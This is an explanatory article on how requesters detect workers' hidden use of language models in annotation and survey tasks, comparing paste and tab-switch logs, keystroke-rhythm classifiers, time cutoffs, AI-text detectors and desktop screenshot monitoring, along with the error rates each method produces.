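# Detecting AI-assisted work in annotation and labeling submissions

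## What is AI-assisted labeling work, and what evidence does it leave?

Data labeling, or annotation, is the paid work of writing, rating and comparing texts so that developers can train and test AI systems on human judgment. Workers, also called annotators, raters or contractors, usually find this work through a labeling platform such as Prolific, Amazon Mechanical Turk or Mercor. The platform connects them with requesters, the companies and researchers who commission the labels and decide whether to accept them. Some workers have a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, do part or all of a task. A submission that a real person produces this way is AI-assisted work, whether or not the rules allow it. Many requesters forbid it, and contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs over it, but a ban's effectiveness depends on whether violations can be detected. The amount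 of evidence AI use leaves depends heavily on what the worker submits.

### What workers hand in

Free-text tasks leave the most evidence. Some workers write model answers for a chatbot to imitate, or explain their judgments in a few sentences. Others write summaries. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize the abstracts of medical papers.

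A rating places one item on a scale or in a category. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies on qualities such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

In comparison tasks, workers judge which of two answers is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 such comparisons. Workers saw a conversation with a chatbot and two possible replies from different models. They picked one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither reply valid, and then justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Each submission therefore contains a number and a short text, but the developers compute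 the preference score from the numbers alone.

### Why requesters want unaided judgment, and when they do not

Wang and colleagues encouraged their workers to search the web for facts but barred them from using language models. A requester could buy a model's opinion directly, without hiring workers, but that opinion often isn't good enough. GPT-4, for example, tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. And for some questions, such as which of two replies people like better or whether a comment is toxic, the requester wants to measure human opinion.

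Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a model's suggestions affect human labels. They had 410 crowdworkers tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, while others saw tags suggested by a model. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. In the main set of 200 excerpts, the crowd's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81 to 87% with them. One theme, people basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 occurrences to 19. The aided labels were also not a reliable measure of GPT-4's performance, because its score against them (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.79, up from 0.47 against the unaided labels, although the model had not changed. The suggestions did not save time, though the aided groups had to answer an extra question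 about each excerpt.

The researchers supplied those suggestions openly, so the experiment tested how a model's opinion influences workers, not how people use a model in secret. A worwho copies a model's answer without reading the item would presumably shift the labels at least as much. In free-text tasks, the concern is that responses become too similar. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports that AI-assisted summaries were of high quality but resembled one another, which is a problem for researchers studying how people write.

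Many requesters nonetheless accept some AI help. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly from language technology. They volunteered, so they were probably more worried about the problem than average. Of the 120 who said when AI use is acceptable, 61 described cases where they would accept some of it. They mentioned grammar polishing most often, followed by factual tasks, checking drafts that a model wrote, and support for non-native speakers. Another 40 would allow AI use freely where it is itself the object of study, and 14 would never allow it. Commercial rules can be much stricter. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids people who review other contractors' work from using even Grammarly or AI translation.

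### From a translated instruction to a copied verdict

A worker may have a model translate the instructions, correct the grammar of a finished answer, suggest points to make, write a draft to revise, or give a judgment to copy. In the most automated case, a browser agent (a language model that operates the web page) reads, clicks and types with hardly any human involvement. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, treat these uses as a continuum with no clear cutoffs.

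In comparison tasks, the amount of visible AI help can be a poor guide to how much it damages the data. A check on the prose flags a worker who weighs both replies, decides, and has a model phrase the justification, even though the judgment is human. It misses a worker who copies the model's preference and writes the justification by hand.

### The traces

A web page can record a good deal about how someone enters an answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones on pages that logged keystrokes, mouse activity, timing, switches to other tabs, and each copy or paste and the text involved. Such a log can distinguish a paragraph composed on the page, which leaves hundreds of keystrokes with pauses and deletions, from one pasted in all at once.

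The wording of an answer can also be evidence, including its polish, its formatting and its similarity to other workers' answers. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed AI use in their data, 28 named an AI-like style as a sign, and the same number named suspiciously fast completion. Free-text answers can also reveal AI use through honeypot items, which are planted questions or instructions that a model responds to differently from a person. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text on a white page, and some participants wrote "hazelnut" as instructed, although the word had nothing to do with the study.

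A bare rating leaves almost none of this evidence. The worker clicks once whether the opinion is their own or a model's, and a click involves no typing, pasting or prose. The log may still record how long the worker took, or that they copied the item or left the tab, but people do those things for other reasons too. A planted item can take the form of a rating, but a careless person might make the same click that is meant to reveal a model's use.

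Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that discrete answers lack the textual features that text detectors depend on. A pick from seven options carries less than three bits of information, and a careful person will often make the same pick as a model, so a single rating is hardly evidence of anything. The remaining evidence is the pattern across many labels. Zhang and colleagues treat a model's labels as "cheap signals", answers that take no effort and tend to agree strongly with one another, and look for workers whose labels contain no information beyond what those signals provide. This requires a series of labels from the same worker and other people's answers to the same questions.

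### How to count a detector's errors

A person or a program has to turn any trace into a flag, which is a judgment that a submission probably involved AI or that a worker probably used it. Suppose a requester receives 100 submissions, 20 AI-assisted and 80 honest, where "honest" means only that the worker didn't use a model.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 15 | 5 | 20 |
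| Honest | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of AI-assisted submissions that the method flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of honest submissions that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged submissions that are AI-assisted, here 15 of 23, or 65%. More than a third of the flags therefore fall on honest work, even though the method flags only a tenth of honest submissions. The base rate is the share of all submissions that are AI-assisted, here 20%. When the base rate is lower, precision is lower too.

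The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is high only when both are high. In the table it is 0.70.

Many detectors produce a score, and the requester decides how high a score warrants a flag. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate AI-assisted cases from honest ones, regardless of where that threshold is set. It is the chance that the detector scores a random AI-assisted case as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with an excellent AUC can still flag far too many people if the requester sets the threshold too low.

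Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead. Xu and Malkin tried a rule that flagged anyone who switched tabs at least as many times as the survey had open-ended questions. The rule was right about 79.9% of 199 participants, but flagging nobody would have been right about 77%, because only 46 were suspected AI users. The published accuracy and F1 score (0.545) together imply that the rule caught 24 of the suspects, missed 22 and flagged 18 other people.

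### Why a flag rarely shows how much help there was

An AI-text classifier uses only a text's final wording to estimate whether a model wrote it. A model chooses many of the words whether it rephrases a worker's own argument or supplies the argument too, so the wording may not show which happened. Most classifiers are also designed to separate wholly human text from wholly generated text, and they give each mixed text a single score.

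AI detectors can flag a large share of human-written texts that a model has only lightly edited. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 human texts from before language models were in wide use, had several models polish them to varying degrees, and ran twelve detectors on the results. When GPT-4o had only minimally polished the texts, the detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of them as AI-written, depending on the detector. One classifier barely distinguished degrees of polishing, flagging 48% of texts after minor polishing and 52% after major polishing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found similar results when they tested commercial products on scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of lightly edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%, and neither product's score separated editing from full drafting.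 The researchers had prompted the model for better and more human-sounding prose, so a grammar check alone would probably trigger fewer flags.

Editing by humans also changes AI detectors' scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. The editing raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered them from others. These tools therefore partly measure the quality of the language.

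Degrees of AI help can still be told apart in principle. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that AI-edited text stays close in style to its human source and far from AI-generated text. A simple classifier using 14 measures of style separated edited from generated text with an AUC of 0.98, but edited from purely human text with an AUC of only 0.80. EditLens, a detector built to measure the extent of editing, was better at separating edited text from human text (AUC up to 0.97) than from generated text (0.85). *MixDetect* (2026) works at the level of single words and separates how much of a text the AI changed from how heavily it changed those parts.

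Shan and colleagues, however, worked with texts such as encyclopedia articles, abstracts and stories, and a 30-word justification contains far less to measure. Even a perfect measure of editing would not show whether the worker or the model made the judgment. Xu and Malkin dropped the distinction between editing and generation and counted any open-ended answer written with a model's help, reasoning that a requester cannot tell corrected grammar from wholesale generation.

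### The missing ground truth

All these error measures require ground truth, which means knowing for certain whether a given submission was AI-assisted. In the table of 100 submissions, that knowledge is assumed. Requesters almost never have it, and neither do most researchers who test detectors on real workers.

Researchers can get known examples of AI-assisted work by staging the AI use. Xu and Malkin ran a pilot in which they randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to work with or without a model, hoping to train detectors on the results. But the students did not behave like paid online workers. They didn't leave the survey for other websites, as online participants often do, and some submitted the model's multi-paragraph answers uncut, which made them easy to spot. A detector tuned on such data would look better than it is. The polishing experiments have a milder form of this problem,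 since the researchers wrote the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues had to simulate their cheating workers.

Field studies observe real workers but have to infer who used AI from another imperfect signal. Veselovsky and colleagues combined keystroke records with a classifier for machine-written text, so their figure is an estimate, and different signals give different estimates. Xu and Malkin say they lacked ground truth. They treated workers as suspected AI users if their copying and pasting looked suspicious or they admitted using AI, so the 79.9% for the tab-switching rule measures agreement with another rule. If the tab-switching rule correctly flagged an AI user whom the other rule missed, that counted as an error. Admissions are also unreliable. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, while 38.8% of the Mechanical Turk workers did, some of them perhaps by clicking at random.

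Honest work is a little easier to confirm, because text written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is almost certainly human. Running a detector on that text shows how often it flags human writing by mistake. Karr and colleagues don't call flags on recent abstracts errors, because nobody knows which authors had AI help. Passing every check is also weak evidence of honest work. Rilla and colleagues found identical nonsensical answers from several participants who had avoided the honeypot, pasted nothing and earned perfect scores on an automated bot test.

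Xu and Malkin suggest that researchers who need ground truth could require workers to record their screens. They call this a last resort, because it invades privacy and a determined worker could still get around it. Workers may also behave differently when they know their screens are being recorded.

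## What do copy, paste and tab-switching records show?

A requester who does not want to record workers' screens can have the task page log how workers use it. The log shows fairly well whether a worker typed an answer, but it shows much less about where the text came from if the worker didn't type it.

### What a page can record

A requester can add JavaScript to a task page to record when a worker presses a key, clicks, copies or pastes. The script stores the type and time of each event, and it can also store the copied or pasted text. It can also record when the page loses focus, which usually means that the worker has gone to another tab or program, and when the worker comes back.

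Suppose a worker copies a 30-word question, leaves the page, returns 40 seconds later and pastes in 60 words that appear nowhere on the page. The script can log each of those steps, but not what the worker did during the 40 seconds, which they may have spent in ChatGPT, on Wikipedia or in a document of their own. It can detect that the cursor has left the page, but can't follow it from there. If the worker consults a chatbot on a phone and types in its answer, the log contains a pause followed by ordinary typing.

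### Two rules for suspicious pasting

Xu and Malkin recruited 250 adults in the United States in July and August 2025, all with approval rates above 98% on Prolific or Mechanical Turk. They disclosed in the consent form that the page would record typing, clicks and mouse movements. They paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI, which removed one reason to hide it.

Isolated copying or pasting meant little. Of the 199 participants who were allowed to paste, 30.7% copied or pasted at least once. Rilla and colleagues had found that up to 45% of participants did so, which Xu and Malkin treat as an upper bound on AI use.

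Xu and Malkin therefore looked for combinations of events. One rule flags anyone who copies survey text at least once and pastes in ten or more words of outside text at least once. Shorter pastes don't count because they are more likely to be small edits. Because the rule requires copying survey text, it doesn't flag people who write an answer themselves and then run it through a grammar checker.

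But a participant can also show a chatbot a screenshot of the question without copying any text. To cover that case, a paste-count rule flags anyone who pastes at least once per open-ended question, or three times in the five-minute survey. The researchers kept the threshold at three for a longer version with more questions.

Sometimes pasted text shows where it came from. One participant pasted an answer containing the words "Ask ChatGPT", which appear when a user selects part of a ChatGPT reply. The participant deleted those words before submitting, so they remained only in the log.

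The table shows how many participants in each condition were flagged by the paste rules or admitted using AI. The last row is an estimate from manual inspection, because the paste rules cannot work where pasting is blocked.

| Condition | Platform | Participants | Suspected AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, asked not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
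| Five-minute survey | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The differences within Prolific reflect counts of four, one and zero people, and none is statistically significant. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is very large, but the Mechanical Turk workers may not all have acted independently. About 41% of those in the five-minute survey, compared with nobody on Prolific, came from closely related internet addresses, which can indicate coordinated participation.

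The workers' own admissions are weaker evidence for the paste rules than they appear. The published percentages imply that 19 of the 49 Mechanical Turk workers admitted using AI and that the rules had already flagged 17 of them. But the rules also flagged 22 of the 30 who admitted nothing. A rule that flags about 80% of everyone will catch most of any subgroup, including people who ticked "yes" at random.

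The study also had no ground truth about who had used AI. Xu and Malkin wrote the rules after inspecting the responses by hand, then found that the rules and the admissions together covered every response they had suspected. This is a reasonable way to develop rules, but testing them would require new participants whose AI use was known.

The platform gap also complicates every comparison between suspects and other participants, because 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. Any difference between the two groups could partly reflect differences between the two platforms' workers.

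Suspects switched tabs significantly more often than others, as one would expect of people who fetch text from elsewhere. But the tab-switching rule missed almost half of the suspects, with an accuracy of 79.9% and an F1 score of 0.545. People also leave a page to answer a message or check a fact, and one visit to a chatbot can supply several answers. Mouse clicks did not help identify suspects, averaging 71.8 for suspects and 69.1 for everyone else.

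### Text that nobody typed

A script can also compare the number of key presses with the length of the finished answer. If an answer has 400 characters but the page recorded only 12 key presses, the worker did not type it there, even if the log contains no paste.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a paper in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, reports three studies that used this comparison, with 928 participants on Prolific between May and July 2025. The tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text to see whether that person could have typed it. About 9% of participants submitted answers that they apparently had not typed, despite measures meant to deter this.

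That figure is close to the 8% in Xu and Malkin's basic Prolific survey, from the same summer. The agreement supports both estimates of how common pasting was on Prolific at the time, but it provides little evidence about AI use, because both methods depend on much the same signal. An earlier preprint of the psychology paper called the flagged answers "AI-assisted responses". The journal version calls them consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding", which is closer to what keystrokes can establish.

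The other findings make it more likely that these people had help. They outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, and they were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, perhaps because they used proxies that hide a computer's real address. They were also less consistent on questionnaire scales, where several questions measure the same trait and a careful person's answers should agree. This suggests some of them outsourced the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. Similarly, 67.4% of Xu and Malkin's suspects answered a simple comprehension question correctly, against 90.9% of others, although the platform difference may explain part of that gap.

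When a requester collects ratings with written justifications, a paste flag on a justification may be a reason to check the same worker's ratings, even if the worker didn't use a model to produce them. In the psychology paper's simulations, undetected cheating at this level shrank observed effects by 10% and raised the number of participants a study needs by up to 30%.

In a study by the data-labeling company Appen, data scientists Arjun Patel and Phoebe Liu assigned crowd workers to write answers with no help, with a search engine allowed, and with generative AI allowed. Every worker did all three and recorded their screen. Appen reports that the median "keypress proportion", presumably the share of recorded input events that were key presses, was 0.918 without help and 0.374 with AI allowed. Workers also deleted less when using AI, and their cursors spent more time outside the window.

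The medians differ widely, but they do not show how much individual workers overlapped, and Appen gives no sensitivity or false positive rate. Distinguishing AI use from search engine use is also a problem, because workers who used a search engine pressed only slightly more keys than those using AI, and far fewer than those writing unaided. Both groups also tended to produce lists and bullet points.

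Many labeling tasks involve searching, and some requesters, such as Wang and colleagues, allow it but forbid language models. Requesters can't enforce that distinction very well with a log that mainly separates text written on the page from text brought in from elsewhere.

### Who gets flagged by mistake, and who gets missed

A worker who looks up an unfamiliar word may copy it and leave the page. Xu and Malkin's paste rules don't flag this worker, who pastes nothing back, but a rule based on tab switches may. If someone drafts answers in a word processor and pastes one into every box, the paste-count rule flags them, and so does a keystroke comparison, because they did all their typing in another program. Xu and Malkin think such drafting is uncommon, since browsers have built-in spell checkers, and suggest telling participants not to do it. That is sensible for a five-minute survey, but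 less obviously reasonable for a contractor who writes long answers all day and does not want to lose one when a page crashes.

Using a translation tool can also meet the copy-and-paste rule. A worker might copy the question into a translation program, write an answer in their own language, translate it and paste the result. This breaks the requester's rules only if they prohibit translation, but nothing in the log would distinguish this worker from one who pasted the question into a chatbot.

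Dictation can also look suspicious. The Survey Data Quality Lab counts an answer as typed only if the page recorded no paste and at least one keystroke, and the text never grew by more than 50 characters at once without corresponding key presses. These conditions are meant to catch text that someone pastes or drags into the box, or that a program inserts. But some dictation software inserts whole phrases without any key presses, so a person who dictates because typing is painful could fail the test even though the words are entirely their own. A requester can reduce this risk by asking about dictation and accessibility tools before the task, provided that workers who say yes don't lose the job.

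The simplest way for AI users to escape detection in the logs is to retype a model's answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people do this, because it would take as long as writing their own. That is plausible for a short opinion survey, where forming an answer takes little effort. But in labeling, a worker may need many minutes to compare two long replies carefully, and far less time to retype a 30-word justification. The paste rules also miss someone who gives a chatbot screenshots but pastes only one or two of its answers.

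Other AI users may leave an incomplete log. Browser extensions can put text into a box without an ordinary paste, and Xu and Malkin found that one browser agent entered its answers without producing any keyboard events. Missing events can be a warning sign, but only if the requester checks that the log is complete. With an automatic rule based on paste counts, a worker whose log is empty will pass.

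### What happened when researchers blocked pasting

Requesters might block pasting if most AI text arrives that way. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* proposed this to make models harder to use. According to Xu and Malkin, that study found that blocking copy and paste and turning the question text into images reduced estimated AI use but did not eliminate it. *Creating web applications for online psychological experiments*, a technical guide, describes blocking pasting and dragging text into a box, but warns that skilled programmers can get around this.

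Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 workers on Mechanical Turk. The page recorded no keystroke data for seven of them (13.7%), though it had done so for every participant in the other conditions. The researchers suspect that these seven altered or disabled the page's script, which would have let them paste freely. Some answers still looked machine-written, including 72 words praising Ada Lovelace in response to a question about whom the worker would like to have dinner with.

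Others put in very little effort. The researchers classed 29.4% of the responses as low quality because the worker answered open-ended questions with "yes" or "no" or wrote something unrelated, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The block may have revealed a problem that AI text had been hiding. Workers who would have pasted a fluent answer without reading the question may have typed a useless one instead. A requester can at least recognize "traffic jam" as a bad answer, so the data might be easier to clean even if more of it is bad.

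The researchers estimate that at least 27.5% of workers may still have used AI when pasting was blocked, and 31.4% said they had. Compared with 83.7% in the unblocked survey, the 27.5% estimate suggests a large drop, but the two figures come from different methods. A requester who blocks pasting has less AI text to find but loses the paste events that help detect it. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it. They expect blocking to work better on other platforms but did not test it on Prolific, where asking participants not to use AI had already reduced the number of suspected users to zero.

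### Prolific's authenticity checks

Requesters no longer need to write these scripts themselves. In May 2025, Prolific released an "LLM authenticity check" that examines more than 15 behaviors, including copying, pasting and tab switching, according to *Authenticity checks*, a post on the company's website (Gordon, 2026). It works only on free-text questions, so it can't check a rating with no written answer. Researchers can use it in several survey programs and in Prolific's own AI Task Builder. A separate bot check looks for browser agents and other automation on all types of question. CloudResearch also advertises AI detection built into its survey platform, Engage.

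Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, a help page for participants, says that the checks examine how people complete a study, not what they write. This protects workers' privacy better than a log that stores every pasted sentence. But if a worker pastes a paragraph from their own notes, nobody can later look at the text and see that.

Prolific acknowledges some of the limits in its instructions to researchers. It recommends putting only one question on each page, so that the behavior can be linked to a particular answer. It also advises against using the LLM check when a task requires outside research, because pasting and switching tabs are then legitimate and will produce false flags. Elsewhere, Prolific says that the check identifies patterns consistent with chatbots and also with content copied from websites, so a flag indicates outside text, which may or may not be AI-generated.

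Prolific reports that the LLM check had a precision of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 0.6% in internal testing. An older help page lists the 98.7% as "accuracy", which is a different measure. The company's descriptions of the check don't include its sensitivity, so a requester can't tell what share of AI users it misses.

If the two published figures come from the same set of submissions, at least 31% of that set was AI-assisted. A false positive rate of 0.6% produces six false flags per 1,000 honest submissions. For those six to make up only 1.3% of all flags, there must be about 456 correct flags, and so at least 456 AI-assisted submissions for every 1,000 honest ones. Xu and Malkin suspected a much lower rate of AI use, 8%, in their basic Prolific survey. At that base rate, the same false positive rate would give a precision of about 94% if the check caught every AI user, and about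 88% if it caught half of them. Those would still be good results, but in the second case roughly one flag in eight would be wrong, compared with one in 77 at the published precision of 98.7%.

The difference matters more where AI use is rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that used Prolific's detection tool on survey responses from 13 companies. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, and about 16% of 400 responses from the thirteenth. If it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest responses here too, these errors would account for up to 29 flags among the 4,800, possibly more than half, but would hardly change the thirteenth company's result.

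### Screenshots of workers' desktops

Some employers of AI trainers monitor more than the task page. In interviews that *New Scientist* published in 2026, a worker under the pseudonym Bob described training AI for a platform called Outlier. Bob had used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a role that included catching others who did so. A program called Hubstaff took screenshots of workers' desktops at random intervals, and Bob searched them for signs of AI, according to a passage of the article that a commenter copied into a forum thread started by Infrapink.

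Bob found signs of AI use in workers' screenshots. According to HuffPost Greece's summary of the interviews, some workers had ChatGPT open in another tab or minimized, and the names of folders on their desktops also revealed AI use. A script on the task page would not have detected any of this. Screenshots can also reveal AI help when a worker submits only a rating and has no text to paste.

Bob's account includes no count of the AI users this method missed, so its detection rate is unknown. The chance of catching someone depends on how long the evidence stays on screen. If a chatbot is visible for a tenth of a shift, six randomly timed screenshots have about a 47% chance of capturing it at least once. A tab left open all day is much easier to catch, but the screenshots never show a chatbot used on a phone. An open ChatGPT tab is ambiguous, because the worker may have used it for something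 else. A screenshot showing the task text in the chat window is much stronger evidence than one showing only the tab's name.

Monitoring of this kind can be a condition of the job. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them"), describes a writer whose offer from Mercor required them to install monitoring software. Hubstaff, on its *AI time tracking* page, offers employers of data-labeling teams records of workers' activity levels and the websites and programs they use. These records cover far more of a person's life than a log of one text box, particularly when contractors work on their own computers.

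Monitoring platforms may also share the information more widely than workers expect. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at three US universities signed up as an employer and tested nine monitoring platforms, including Hubstaff. They found that some of the most common programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

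## Do working time and typing rhythm give AI use away?

A worker who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves no paste in the log, but the log still records when they pressed each key. A requester can use it to measure how long the task took and to study the typing rhythm, meaning where the worker paused, how long each burst of typing lasted, and what they deleted or revised. Rhythm is a much better signal than total time, but it detects copying, and people also copy from sources other than chatbots.

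### Do AI users finish faster?

Many researchers think fast completion is a sign of AI use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, it was one of the two signs respondents named most often. But in Xu and Malkin's drone survey, suspected AI users took longer, with a median of 606.5 seconds compared with 372.0 for everyone else.

That difference was not statistically significant (p = .118), and it may have more to do with the two platforms' workforces than with AI. Some people probably had several jobs open at once, so the time measured from the first page to the last would include time they spent on other jobs. Still, there was no sign that suspected AI users were faster.

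The researchers in the survey may be right about the cases they noticed. But if they look for AI use among fast finishers, they will find the fast AI users and overlook the slow ones. The time AI saves also depends on how much work the task takes. On one open-ended question, Xu and Malkin's other participants wrote a median of 12 words, which takes about 14 seconds to type at 50 words a minute. Switching to a chatbot and back hardly saves time on an answer that short, but it could save most of half an hour on an essay.

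### Setting a cutoff

Suppose workers compare two chatbot replies of about 300 words each and write a short justification. In a supervised pilot, honest workers take a median of six minutes, and about two thirds take between 3.6 and 9.9 minutes. As is usual with working times, there is a long tail of slow finishers, so the common rule of flagging anyone more than two standard deviations below the mean doesn't work. The mean is 6.8 minutes and the standard deviation is 3.6, so the cutoff would be below zero.

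A fraction of the median works better. One third of the median is two minutes, slightly less than the 2.4 minutes someone reading 250 words a minute needs for the two replies alone.

Now suppose 1,000 people do the task and 100 of them use AI, which saves a minute. Those 100 then have a median time of five minutes, with the same relative spread.

| Cutoff | AI-assisted flagged (of 100) | Honest flagged (of 900) | Precision |
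|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3 | 13 | 19% |
| 3 minutes | 15 | 75 | 17% |
| 4 minutes | 33 | 188 | 15% |

Flagging people at random would give a precision of 10%, so none of these cutoffs is much use for finding AI. How well a cutoff works depends almost entirely on how much time AI saves. If the AI users had a median of two minutes, the lowest cutoff would catch half of them, and about four in five of the people it flagged would be AI users. If they were slower than honest workers, as they may have been in the drone survey, it would catch almost none of them.

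Some honest workers who finish in under two minutes have skimmed or guessed, but others know the task very well. A worker who has judged hundreds of such pairs may see from the first lines that one reply ignores the question and not need to read the rest. Velutharambath and colleagues call very fast completion a robust sign of low effort that justifies exclusion whatever the cause. That seems right for workers who skimmed or guessed but unfair to experienced ones, and label accuracy would separate the two groups better than completion time does.

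Their own survey is a real example of a cutoff that did little about AI. The median respondent took 13.8 minutes, and the researchers dropped anyone who took less than two, which apparently removed six of 162 people. Nine of the 155 who remained said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. (Nobody had asked them not to.)

### How composing differs from copying

A person composing a text keeps switching between deciding what to say, finding the words, typing them and judging the result. They type in bursts, with long pauses before new sentences, and often go back to insert or delete something. A person copying only has to read a few words, remember them and type them. Their pauses fall more often within and after words, probably because they have typed all they remember and have to look back at the source.

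Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, measured how well typing habits distinguish writing an essay from retyping one. Before ChatGPT's release, they had 4,992 Mechanical Turk workers write argumentative essays, with half an hour for each, on a page that logged every keystroke. They then paid other workers to retype 500 of the better essays, which averaged 365 words.

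| Average per essay | Composed | Retyped |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (counting those over 0.2 seconds) | 1.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Pauses within words | 409 | 765 |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Final text as a share of all text typed | 82% | 95% |

The researchers used 65 measures of this kind to train a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on 70% of the essays and tested it on the other 300, and it classified 297 of those (99%) correctly.

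The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the model's three errors. The test should have contained 150 essays of each kind, so the more likely account is that the model flagged two honest essays and missed one copied essay. The writers of the two flagged honest essays made zero and three insertions, and one of them deleted nothing. Their essays were on topic and free of mistakes. Crossley and colleagues suggest that these writers either planned carefully and typed fluently or had help from GPT-3, which already existed, so the ground truth is not quite certain.

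The 99% comes from easy conditions. The copyists were told to copy the text word for word and had no reason to hide it. They were also different people from the composers, recruited separately, and the texts were long. Crossley and colleagues describe an earlier study by Conijn and colleagues that used shorter texts, around 650 characters, and reached 78% in telling emails from a copied fable.

### New people, new tasks and short answers

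Studies since then have used real ChatGPT text and included people who paraphrase it. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, had 69 university students produce answers of 100 to 120 words by writing unaided, retyping ChatGPT's answers, and paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers. They trained their detection models on some students and tested them on others.

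With all the questions pooled, the best model recognized all of the retyped work, 95% of the unaided work and 83% of the paraphrased work. The hardest part was separating paraphrased from unaided work, which makes sense because someone who rewords a text also has to find words and revise them. Weaker models misclassified up to 17% of the unaided work.

The researchers combined each student's six answers before classifying them, so these figures apply to samples of at least 600 words, not to single short answers. A 30-word justification gives the model a twentieth as much text.

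Changing the type of question also lowered accuracy. Roh and colleagues trained models on questions that asked students to remember, explain or apply something and tested them on questions that called for analysis, evaluation or new ideas, then did the reverse. Models that relied on the timing of individual keys fell from about 93% accuracy on mixed questions to below 72%. Models based on pauses, bursts and deletions did better, at 81 to 87%. A labeling platform that tunes a detector on one kind of task would therefore need to test it again for another kind.

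Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, report F1 scores of about 0.97 on people whose typing the models had not seen, and 0.98 on new keyboards. These scores probably overstate how well the models detect AI use. The keyboard tests used a dataset that contained no AI text, and its copied material all came from one speech by Steve Jobs. The models also used features of the wording, such as nouns and names per sentence, so they may partly have learned to recognize the speech. On the ChatGPT-assisted answers that the researchers collected, the same types of model scored about 0.90 for retyped text and 0.76 for paraphrased text. A neural network scored higher on the paraphrased text (0.87), but only 0.69 on new people.

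When Mehta and colleagues trained these models on some datasets and tested them on others, all of them scored between 0.63 and 0.88 except the neural network, which did worse. A detector can get a middling score and still be useless. One model scored 0.72 on the ChatGPT data even though it put nearly every sample in the same class, with an error rate of 95% for one class and 1% for the other. A detector that flagged every sample would score 0.67 if half the samples were AI-assisted.

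All the methods except the neural network classified stretches of 1,000 keystrokes, or roughly 160 words. A requester would have to combine five or six short justifications by the same worker to reach that length, and the result would apply to the whole batch, so the requester couldn't tell which justifications the worker had copied.

Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, instead tests whether the typist slows down before difficult words. People composing text do, while people copying it type at much the same pace however difficult the next word is. Condrey, who works for Writerslogic, combined an approximation of this measure with six others and reached an AUC of 0.83 on essays by unseen writers, against a mixture of plain pasting and increasingly skilled imitation. This approach also favors long texts. Condrey's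 estimate that the test would almost always detect copying applies to documents of more than 1,500 words.

### How far imitation undermines the method

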